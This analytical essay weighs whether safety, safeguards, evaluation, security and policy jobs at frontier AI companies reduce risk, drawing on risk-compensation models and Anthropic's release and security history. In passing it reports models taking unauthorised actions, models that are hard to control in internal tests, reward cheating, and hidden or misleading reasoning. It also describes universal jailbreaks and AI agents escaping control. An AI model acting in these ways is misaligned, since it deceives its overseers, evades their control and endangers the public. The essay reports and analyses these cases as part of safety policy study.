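The main reply to Trammell was based on this point. A commenter doubted that AI companies were showing "meaningful restraint", and thought they might well continue at full speed until they succeeded or killed everyone. If so, the companies have no caution for safety work to erode, and the work simply reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed about the companies as they were when he wrote. He thought restraint was weak because the models were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but that this could change when companies could build systems that offered enormous benefits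 at a large risk. By late 2026 restraint had increased to some extent, since Anthropic had paused general releases of its new frontier models.

People who dismiss safety work at these companies often believe both that the companies are racing without regard for danger and that protective staff make them bolder. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because a company that already ignores danger can't get much bolder. The objection that safety work leads to more risk-taking is strongest against a fairly careful company that would slow down a lot if its leaders were frightened, which is the kind of company many worried people prefer to join.

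### The other assumptions

The effect of safety work depends heavily on whether the company sees it before deciding how far to go, as it does in Trammell's model. If the company decided first and the safety work came afterwards, the chance of survival would improve. Real companies are somewhere in between, and risk is lower during any delay before they respond. That delay is probably shorter for an employee's work than for an outside researcher's, because managers know about a new protection as soon as it works and may have planned a launch around it.

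Trammell also assumes that the company does no safety work of its own. A company that gets more help may spend less on safety itself, which economists call crowding out. This would reduce the benefit of a hire even if the company's appetite for risk didn't change. But the computing power that safety work uses can increase the benefit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) points out that taking computing power from capability research delays more capable models, while taking it from customers doesn't. A safety team that gets computing power from the researchers training the next model therefore slows that model down, regardless of what the team's own work achieves.

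Some safety work reduces risk by a larger proportion in some models than in others. Trammell recommends work that improves the safety of a medium-capability system the company was going to deploy anyway, but not of a more dangerous system it was too frightened to deploy. He admits there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems, including that fewer people may be doing so.

The model also assumes that the company judges the risk correctly. If the company always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is then 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4, so safety work still backfires, and the danger is higher throughout than if the company judged the risk correctly. Another commenter thought that safety researchers and company leaders differ mainly in their beliefs about the risk, rather than in their values. Trammell was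 less sure that their values are so similar, but showed that a steady disagreement about the risk doesn't change whether safety work helps.

It does matter if a company misjudges how much a particular piece of work achieves. Suppose a new team does nothing for safety, so that S stays at 2, but executives believe it has raised S to 4. They choose C = 3, and survival drops from 61% to 22%. Companies accused of safetywashing are usually accused of misleading outsiders, but this example shows that it can be even more dangerous when a company believes its own claims. For this reason, one commenter suggested publicising how little some safety projects have achieved.

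A company also won't take more risk because a harm it never worried about has become less likely. In Trammell's model, a catastrophe wipes out the company's payoff along with everyone else's, so the company cares about all of the danger. But many real harms fall mostly on outsiders, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, and work to prevent those harms should lead companies to take less additional risk in response.

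### Races between two companies

Competition might make risk compensation stronger, and NASCAR helps to explain why. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, so fear of crashing is often the only thing holding them back, and safer cars reduce that fear. An airline pilot, by contrast, gains almost nothing by flying recklessly. AI companies in a close race look more like the racing drivers, but each company's choice also depends on its rival's, which can change the result.

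*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies and finds that faster progress on safety makes racing less attractive. Each company chooses a speed of development between zero (pausing) and one (racing flat out). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than one. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

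The companies can race, or they can pace themselves by moving up together with the threshold. Which of these can last depends on the risk from racing (call it h), on how quickly a company's profit grows with its own capability (α), and on how quickly its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows (β):

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.
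- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and all-out racing can't.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the risk above the threshold is a constant h = 0.6. When safety advances slowly, at g = 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.8 and 1.6. The risk is below both, so the companies race. At g = 0.5 the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is between them, so the companies might either race or pace themselves. At g = 0.8 the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4. The risk is above both, so the companies pace themselves. Companies that pace themselves advance at speed g, so when safety research moves quickly they give up little by waiting for it, and going faster isn't worth risking a disaster.

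In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability does speed up when safety does, as the acceleration objection implies. But the companies never go beyond what is safe, so the extra speed does no harm. This is reassuring only if a safe threshold exists and both companies can see it. In Trammell's model, any capability above zero carries some risk, which may well be closer to the truth about advanced AI. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can still last however close safety progress comes to full speed.

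In their model, a higher h favours pacing, so protective work that lowers h favours racing. In the example with g = 0.5, reducing h from 0.6 to 0.4 takes it below the lower cutoff, and the companies can no longer sustain pacing. Work that raises the threshold, by making more capable models safe, encourages restraint, but work that makes it less deadly to go beyond the threshold removes a reason for restraint. People call both kinds of work "safety", and the same person at a company may do both.

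### Earlier work by Trager, Dafoe and colleagues

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, also finds compensation in a model of two rival states. Both states gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

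In one worked example, two states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If the powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait, which is safer. Above about 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. An engineer who cut the chance of disaster from 18% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous. A much larger improvement would make it safer, because a powerful version that almost never causes disasters does little harm even if both states deploy it.

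Safety improvements are more likely to help when the rivals are more hostile, which fits the reply to Trammell. States that dread losing are already cutting corners, so they have less caution left to give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a capable state that has fallen behind a hostile rival may take more risk than it would in a close race.

### How much of the gain companies might give back

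These models show that compensation can happen, but not how much to expect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies it for three companies. In its model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A company that goes faster is more likely to become the commercial leader, and it ignores most of the danger it adds because that danger also falls on its rivals.

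Gan's model starts with companies spending 50% of their computing power on capability research and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if the companies kept that share at 50%, but they raise it to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tries, the extra capability research cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk, so most of the benefit of safety work remains.

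The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed several of the other inputs, so the 26% to 34% range is not a measurement. The result is useful mainly as a counterexample to the idea that competition must make safety work harmful. The racing companies in Gan's model are already moving fast, so they have limited room to speed up further when safety research improves. Companies that follow a common rule hold back far more, and the same improvement leads them to almost quadruple the tiny share of computing power they use for capability research. The chance of catastrophe under the rule still falls, from 5.8% to 4.9%.

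### Whether safety work holds back the careful

Some critics of technical safety research have nearly the opposite worry, that it will slow down careful companies and let careless ones take the lead. Companies with better models attract more investment and can use those models to speed up their own research, so a small lead tends to grow. Meeting safety standards takes time and computing power, and without regulation, only careful companies will adopt new ones. Each new protection that researchers recommend could therefore set careful companies back further, until a company that ignored the recommendations is in the lead.

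The weakest step is the claim that higher standards make a company slower. This is probably true of long test schedules and strict access controls, but some safety work makes products better, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Anthropic, which has a reputation for being more careful than most, was leading the industry in late 2026. It might have been further ahead with lower standards, so this doesn't refute the argument, but careful companies haven't so far dropped out of the race. It is also somewhat uncertain how rivals respond when one company holds back. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, though this reduction is only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

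The worry that protections burden careful companies has different implications for the four roles than risk compensation does. If protections are a burden, a security engineer who finds an efficient way to meet a strict standard is doing something valuable, because the company can keep its standards without falling behind competitors. If the company responds to protections by taking more risk, the same efficiency is part of the problem. A critic who uses both arguments against the same job has to explain why the work would both slow the company down and speed it up. For any particular protection, one effect is likely to be much larger than the other.

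### People playing an AI race

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in races like these. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment in which pairs of participants played companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

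Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that could wipe out the winner's earnings. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The experimenters analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
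| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

People played about equally safely at 90% and 60%, with a negligible difference between the groups (Cohen's d of −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small), although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90%. A separate measure of participants' taste for gambling didn't predict their choices. People in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often than those in the other two groups, by a small to moderate amount (d of 0.34 and 0.32).

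That looks like risk compensation, but it is very weak. A player in the 60% group who won after making the average number of Unsafe choices would have faced about a 33% risk of a setback. In the 10% group, the risk would have been 6.4%, compared with 5.6% if people had played as they did in the 60% group. By this rough calculation, riskier play offset about 3% of the safety gain. This may overstate the effect, because the experimenters added the 10% group later and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On the other hand, players had only two choices and already picked the riskier one more than half the time, which left them less room to compensate than a company would have.

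People responded much more to each other. In the simpler version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experimenters hadn't planned any of these comparisons in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

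We can't infer from an online game played for a few pounds how executives would behave with billions at stake. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, if the pattern carries over, how much risk a company takes depends more on what its rivals are doing than on how well its own staff protect it. Someone considering a safeguards job would then have less reason to worry that their work would lead the company to take more risk, and getting rivals to act together would matter more.

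### Which jobs add safety and which add information

Of the four roles, safeguards work comes closest to increasing S, because a good classifier makes each release less likely to end in disaster. The company may therefore compensate by taking more risk, especially if it would otherwise have been afraid to release the model. Building a classifier for a model that is already on sale fits Trammell's advice well. A general method that will also protect the next three models does more good if the company's plans are fixed, but it gives the company more room to take extra risk if those plans can change.

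The effect of security work on risk-taking depends on what the work prevents. Stopping a hostile government from stealing a model's weights mostly protects people outside the company, so it is unlikely to make executives much bolder. Controls that stop a company's own AI agents from escaping or causing damage could have a larger effect, because executives have good reason to fear those accidents and may run many more agents once they feel that someone has them under control.

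Evaluation mainly changes what the company believes about S, so its effect depends on whether the company was too confident or too cautious. Suppose again that k = 1, the true S is 2, and executives think it is 4. An accurate test would lead them to cut C from 3 to 1, raising survival from 22% to 61%. But if they had thought S was only 1, they would have stayed at C = 0 with no risk, and the same test would lead them to raise C to 1 and accept a 39% chance of catastrophe. People who think AI companies are overconfident should therefore expect honest evaluation to make them more careful on average. The commenter who stressed restraint added that when companies disagree about the danger, the one that thinks it is lowest will press ahead, so evidence that brings their views together can make everyone safer even if it doesn't change the average view.

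Tests also reveal how capable a company's models are, and the effect of this on a race is less clear. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that can hide its progress for a while may be tempted to race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden and make pacing easier to sustain. Gan concludes that the audits in the White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain just as much from speeding up. These conclusions differ partly because Gan's companies choose their research share once and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its word. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that rivals compete less when openness about capabilities shows they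 are far apart, but may drastically cut safety to win when it shows they are close. Overall, openness makes the race safer unless a small lead is enough to decide it.

Of the four roles, only policy staff can change how far companies are allowed to go. In the example with k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 reduced survival to 47% because the company was free to raise C to 3. If a law had held C at 1, the same safety work would have raised survival to 78%. Policy employees who help pass such a law make their colleagues' protective work more effective, while those who help defeat it leave the company free to use that work to go faster.

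## Whether safeguards permit releases that would otherwise wait

Once a company makes misuse protections a condition of release, the people who build the protections also make the release possible. A manager who wants to launch a model needs the safeguards team to succeed, which gives the team a stronger claim on money and computing power. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its 2023 framework would lead staff to treat important safeguards as "requirements for launching (and training) new models", and says the framework led it to build better classifiers.

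### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's framework grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 required stronger protections against people misusing the model to build such weapons (the deployment standard) and against theft of the model weights (the security standard).

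As Anthropic explained the rule, a model needed the higher level if it reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't yet established that the model was far enough below one. Tests of whether a model could help a weapon-maker are often inconclusive, and under this rule an inconclusive result counted as a reason for more protection.

Anthropic began building the ASL-3 protections before any model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't require them, but the company expected that upcoming models might. Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) reports that Anthropic announced the new level on May 22, 2025. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under it, although Anthropic still hadn't determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

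The main deployment protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' messages and the model's replies and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's protections on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The classifiers were not meant to stop someone from learning a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and ran slower checks to catch any that got through. When it found one, it could generate similar examples and train a new classifier on them.

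Without this work, Anthropic could have stayed within its policy only by holding Opus 4 back, showing that the model was well below the threshold, or changing the policy. It did change part of the policy eight days before the announcement. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote, which removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. Whatever its merits for security, the change shows that a company can comply with its policy by changing what the policy requires.

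We can't tell from the Opus 4 release whether Anthropic would have delayed the launch if its protections hadn't been ready. The team had prepared early, so the protections were ready when the model was. A company that takes its conditions very seriously and prepares well will never have to delay a launch visibly, so the lack of a delay doesn't distinguish it from a company that would have launched regardless.

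### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Claude Mythos is a better test, because Anthropic did hold back an early version. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and organisations that maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic then thought no existing safeguards were good enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on June 9.

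Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched that day for approved organisations, but different safeguards. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier detects one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told about the switch. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did so again in November with version 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed the Fable models, with their safeguards, to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly.

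So what changed between April and June? It wasn't that the model had become less dangerous, since Anthropic told Glasswing partners to expect Mythos 5 to be about as strong as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. By its account, the safeguards had improved:

- The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive hacking in general, including the steps before and after a break-in. With them switched on, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests.
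- Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in return for rewards, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards one in a short initial test.
- Anthropic stopped relying on a narrow list of forbidden biology topics, because it had become worried about well-resourced attackers, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.
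- It began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, so that staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

Cost may also have played a part. Anthropic charged less than half as much for the new models as for Mythos Preview, which suggests they were cheaper to run and easier to offer to millions of people. But the company had said in advance that release would depend on the safeguards, and its release announcement said they were now "robust enough".

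Anthropic also said openly that it had designed these safeguards so that it could release Fable safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A filter that blocks nearly all biology is quicker to build than one that distinguishes vaccine researchers from poisoners. The safeguards engineers who worked on Fable in the spring of 2026 therefore almost certainly brought its general release forward.

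Release depended on more than the models' classifiers. Anthropic later suspended access to both models for a time, and restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved. The company had always shared the capabilities with some outsiders. It extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and by November security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Anthropic had planned a similar arrangement in 2025 that would let some users of its models bypass the classifiers. Every approved organisation is one more place where an attacker might reach the model without its filters, so much of the protection depends on the staff who check applicants.

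The classifiers also do little to stop a model from misbehaving without a malicious user, because they screen what users ask for. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the two incidents that preceded Anthropic pausing some of its training for several weeks. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards team had met the condition it was responsible for, which helped put on general sale a model whose other risks were less well controlled.

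### What the classifiers cost

Safeguards take up computing power and staff time, and they reduce customers' goodwill. The smaller these burdens are, the more attractive it is for a company to release a model with safeguards.

Anthropic's classifiers check every turn of a conversation with an Opus model, according to the 2025 recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said its tests suggested these checks would add only "moderate" computing costs, but it didn't give a figure. In February 2026 it said it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost to the company.

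It has said more about false alarms. At launch, Fable's classifiers diverted a request in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Some of those requests were presumably dangerous, so the classifiers must have interrupted an even smaller share of sessions by mistake. But while a programmer might use Fable for weeks without noticing the classifiers, a biologist would get answers from the weaker model for most of their work.

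In Anthropic's published results, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, which suggests that the safeguards have little effect on customers doing that mix of work. The gap would be much larger on protein design and hacking tests, for which Anthropic lists only the Mythos score.

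If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, switching to a weaker model still gives the user an answer from a capable model instead of a refusal. Mistakes therefore inconvenience users less, and the company can make its classifiers stricter. Verification programmes help in a similar way, because the customers whom strict classifiers would annoy most can apply to have them lifted. Both measures make a released model safer, and they also remove a commercial reason for not releasing it.

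Testing the safeguards is also getting cheaper. Anthropic aimed to find at least as many serious jailbreaks by its own methods as all the participants in its rewards programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on October 6, nearly three months early, with an automated system. It compared the system with the results of outside testing of its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. If software can check a new classifier as well as hundreds of people can, a company can sell a model sooner after finishing it.

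One commenter under the recruitment post saw falling costs as a reason to work on something else. They argued that misuse through a company's own service was much closer to being solved, or at least to being solved cheaply, than misalignment, and that most people who could do the safeguards job could reduce risk more by working on misalignment. The objection is fair, but it concerns how much good the job does, not whether it does harm.

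### What would have happened without the team

If a model is dangerous and no safeguards are ready, the company might release it anyway, withhold it, or delay the release while it develops some.

A safeguards team reduces expected harm only if the company would be likely enough to release the model unguarded without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse would do 10 units of harm if the company released the model unguarded, 2 if it released it with safeguards, and none if it withheld it. The company releases the guarded model if it has the team, so the harm is 2. Without the team, it releases the model unguarded with probability p and otherwise withholds it, so the expected harm is 10p. The team therefore reduces expected harm only if p is more than 20 percent.

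The 20 percent changes a lot with the assumptions. In general, if the guarded release does g units of harm, the unguarded one u, and the company's other option a, the team reduces harm when

p > (g − a) / (u − a)

| Assumptions | Guarded (g) | Unguarded (u) | Other option (a) | p must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 10 | 0 (withhold) | 20% |
| Better safeguards | 0.5 | 10 | 0 (withhold) | 5% |
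| Company would only delay | 2 | 10 | 1 (delay) | 11% |
| Any release speeds up the race | 3 | 11 | 0 (withhold) | 27% |

Good safeguards are much easier to justify than mediocre ones. If they prevent 95 percent of the harm, even a 1 in 20 chance that the model would otherwise have been released unguarded is enough to justify them. The case for the team is also stronger if the alternative was a delay, because the guarded model would have come out later anyway. In the third row, waiting halves the time the model is on sale, and so halves the harm. The last row adds one unit of harm to any release, because sales pay for the next model and a launch may push rivals to respond. Someone who worries mainly about the race would add far more, and might conclude that the team does harm unless an unguarded release was very likely.

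None of the rows includes the benefits of a release, which also matter. Mythos models have helped defenders secure important software, so withholding a model may allow some attacks that it would have helped prevent. However, Anthropic's restricted release provided part of that benefit before a Fable model existed.

The critic of the recruitment post pointed out that models anyone can download and run were some 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and that most misuse risk came from companies other than Anthropic. Once a comparable unguarded model is freely available, an attacker can use that instead, and what Anthropic did with its own model no longer makes much difference. This shrinks the harm from guarded and unguarded releases by roughly the same proportion, so the 20 percent stays about the same, but less is at stake, whether the effect is good or bad.

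The head of Anthropic's safeguards team replied that good protections at one company can improve those at others. Anthropic's work had influenced him when he worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind. He also said Anthropic planned to keep publishing its safeguards research. Another commenter thought the best reason to do safeguards work was that the methods, and perhaps the politics, might carry over to misaligned models. The table leaves out both of these possible benefits.

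The test so far has compared having a team with having none, but a new hire joins an existing team and usually makes its safeguards a little better or gets them ready a little sooner. Suppose that, without the hire, the guarded model would be on sale for 12 months before a successor replaced it, with its 2 units of harm spread evenly over that time. If the hire brings the launch forward by a month and the successor still arrives on the same date, the public faces 13 months of risk instead of 12. The hire then has to reduce the harm per month by at least a thirteenth, or about 8 percent, to offset the extra month. An engineer who improves the classifiers on a model that customers already use adds no months of risk, so even a 1 percent improvement is a gain, unless it leads executives to take more risk elsewhere.

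A person who wants to do safeguards work without speeding up releases should therefore prefer jobs that mostly protect existing models, such as reviewing flagged accounts, over jobs building classifiers for the next launch. The classifier work may still prevent more harm in total.

### How firmly companies hold to their conditions

The more strictly a company follows its own safety rules, the less likely it is to release a model without adequate protections, and the more responsible its safeguards team is for each release. Under its original framework, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If the company had been certain to honour this pledge, it would never have released a model without them. Each success by the safeguards team would then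 have led to the release of a model that the company would otherwise have held back.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may be less safe. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

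Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had expected it to be fairly clear when a model crossed a threshold, but its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not confidently say they were safe, though the results did not show serious danger either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. It also feared that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic admits it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but says this would have defeated their purpose.

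This is more honest than quietly watering down the standards. Still, Anthropic had promised to stop in certain circumstances and withdrew the promise as those circumstances came closer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer served the company's interests, and showing that it was open for business.

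Within about two months, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a model it could have sold widely, which doesn't fit that description very well. The February framework doesn't seem to have required the restriction. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which were a large part of the worry about Mythos. Executives held the model back mainly on their own judgement. That is encouraging evidence about those executives at that time, but when no rule requires a company to withhold a model, the company is also free to release it.

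Under the newer framework, Anthropic still says it will maintain protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, regardless of what rivals do. Its promises are much weaker for "highly capable" models, its term for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay such models in two situations.

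- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation looks likely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to get. A single careless competitor is enough to rule out the second situation. If, as is more probable, the race is close and at least one rival is careless, neither promise requires Anthropic to wait, though it says it would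 "strongly consider" pausing anyway. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose.

One of Anthropic's next two models may well be the first to test what the company does under these clauses. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company had said a day earlier, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one was about a single model.

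The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. These limits are worthwhile, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

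Clauses like these make companies more likely to release a model with weak safeguards or none when the race is close. This strengthens the case for safeguards work, because the people who build safeguards aren't responsible for releases that would have happened anyway.

In August 2026, executives used safeguards as a reason not to pause. OpenAI had found that its unreleased model Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks, and it introduced new safety practices. Around the same week, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That conclusion was reasonable if the safeguards were as good as Anthropic believed, but otherwise the people who built them had helped their company make a bad decision.

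### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they were selling. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and several employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

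OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic's last point is correct, and it complicates the test. Companies use their unreleased models, so a withheld model can still do harm, which the example above assumed it could not. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. But the company would probably use the model internally whether or not it sold it, so this harm mostly doesn't affect the comparison between releasing and withholding. It does matter if withholding the model leads the company to use it more, for instance because its own researchers get the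 computing power that customers would have used.

The employees also fear problems other than misuse. They describe models that cheat to earn rewards in training, and that hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents does nothing about these problems. A release may depend on several protections, and executives might treat the safeguards team's finished work as sufficient while the others are still missing. Before accepting a safeguards job, an applicant would do well to ask which risks could still stop a launch once the classifiers work, and who has the authority to stop it.

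Six days after Mills's article, Anthropic announced the pause in general releases described earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the separate delay to training the next model could last beyond January if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

While the pause lasts, Anthropic is very unlikely to make an unguarded general release. By the simplest version of the test, safeguards work there is hardest to defend during this period, because the company really is waiting for it. But Anthropic calls for a pause of limited length, so without the team's work the release would realistically be delayed, not cancelled, and the table shows that this lowers the bar for justifying the work. The staff transfers described earlier also mean that one more engineer will probably shorten the wait by very little. That engineer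 could have more influence on how good the classifiers are when executives decide to resume, particularly if the engineer is willing to say that the classifiers aren't ready.

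## What security work protects and what it permits

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any misuse classifier, so the safeguards team's work protects the public only as long as the security team prevents theft. Security can also delay a model much earlier than safeguards do, because a company may refuse to start training until it can protect the weights.

### Five levels of protection

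Most discussion of the subject uses a scale from RAND, an American policy research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could withstand. According to Irregular's summary of the same title, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each.

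| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mostly state agencies |
| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of detailed requirements, defines it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. A company's security level can also fall without any change in its defenses, because attackers improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, and proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

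### Where the companies stand

The companies don't say which level they have reached, so *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives only the speaker's personal estimate. The clearest evidence about any one company comes from Anthropic's own documents.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covered: activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard didn't cover a determined state effort aimed specifically at Anthropic. It roughly matches level 3 on RAND's scale, except in how it treats insiders.

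Eight days before announcing Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders its security standard covered. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all insiders working for a state and all sophisticated ones. The old standard arguably required strong protection against an ordinary engineer bribed by a foreign government to copy the weights, but the new one didn't. Anthropic may have narrowed the standard because it couldn't meet the old wording in time, but outsiders can't check this. Its counterintelligence hiring in 2026 suggests that it now takes the danger of insiders working for a state more seriously.

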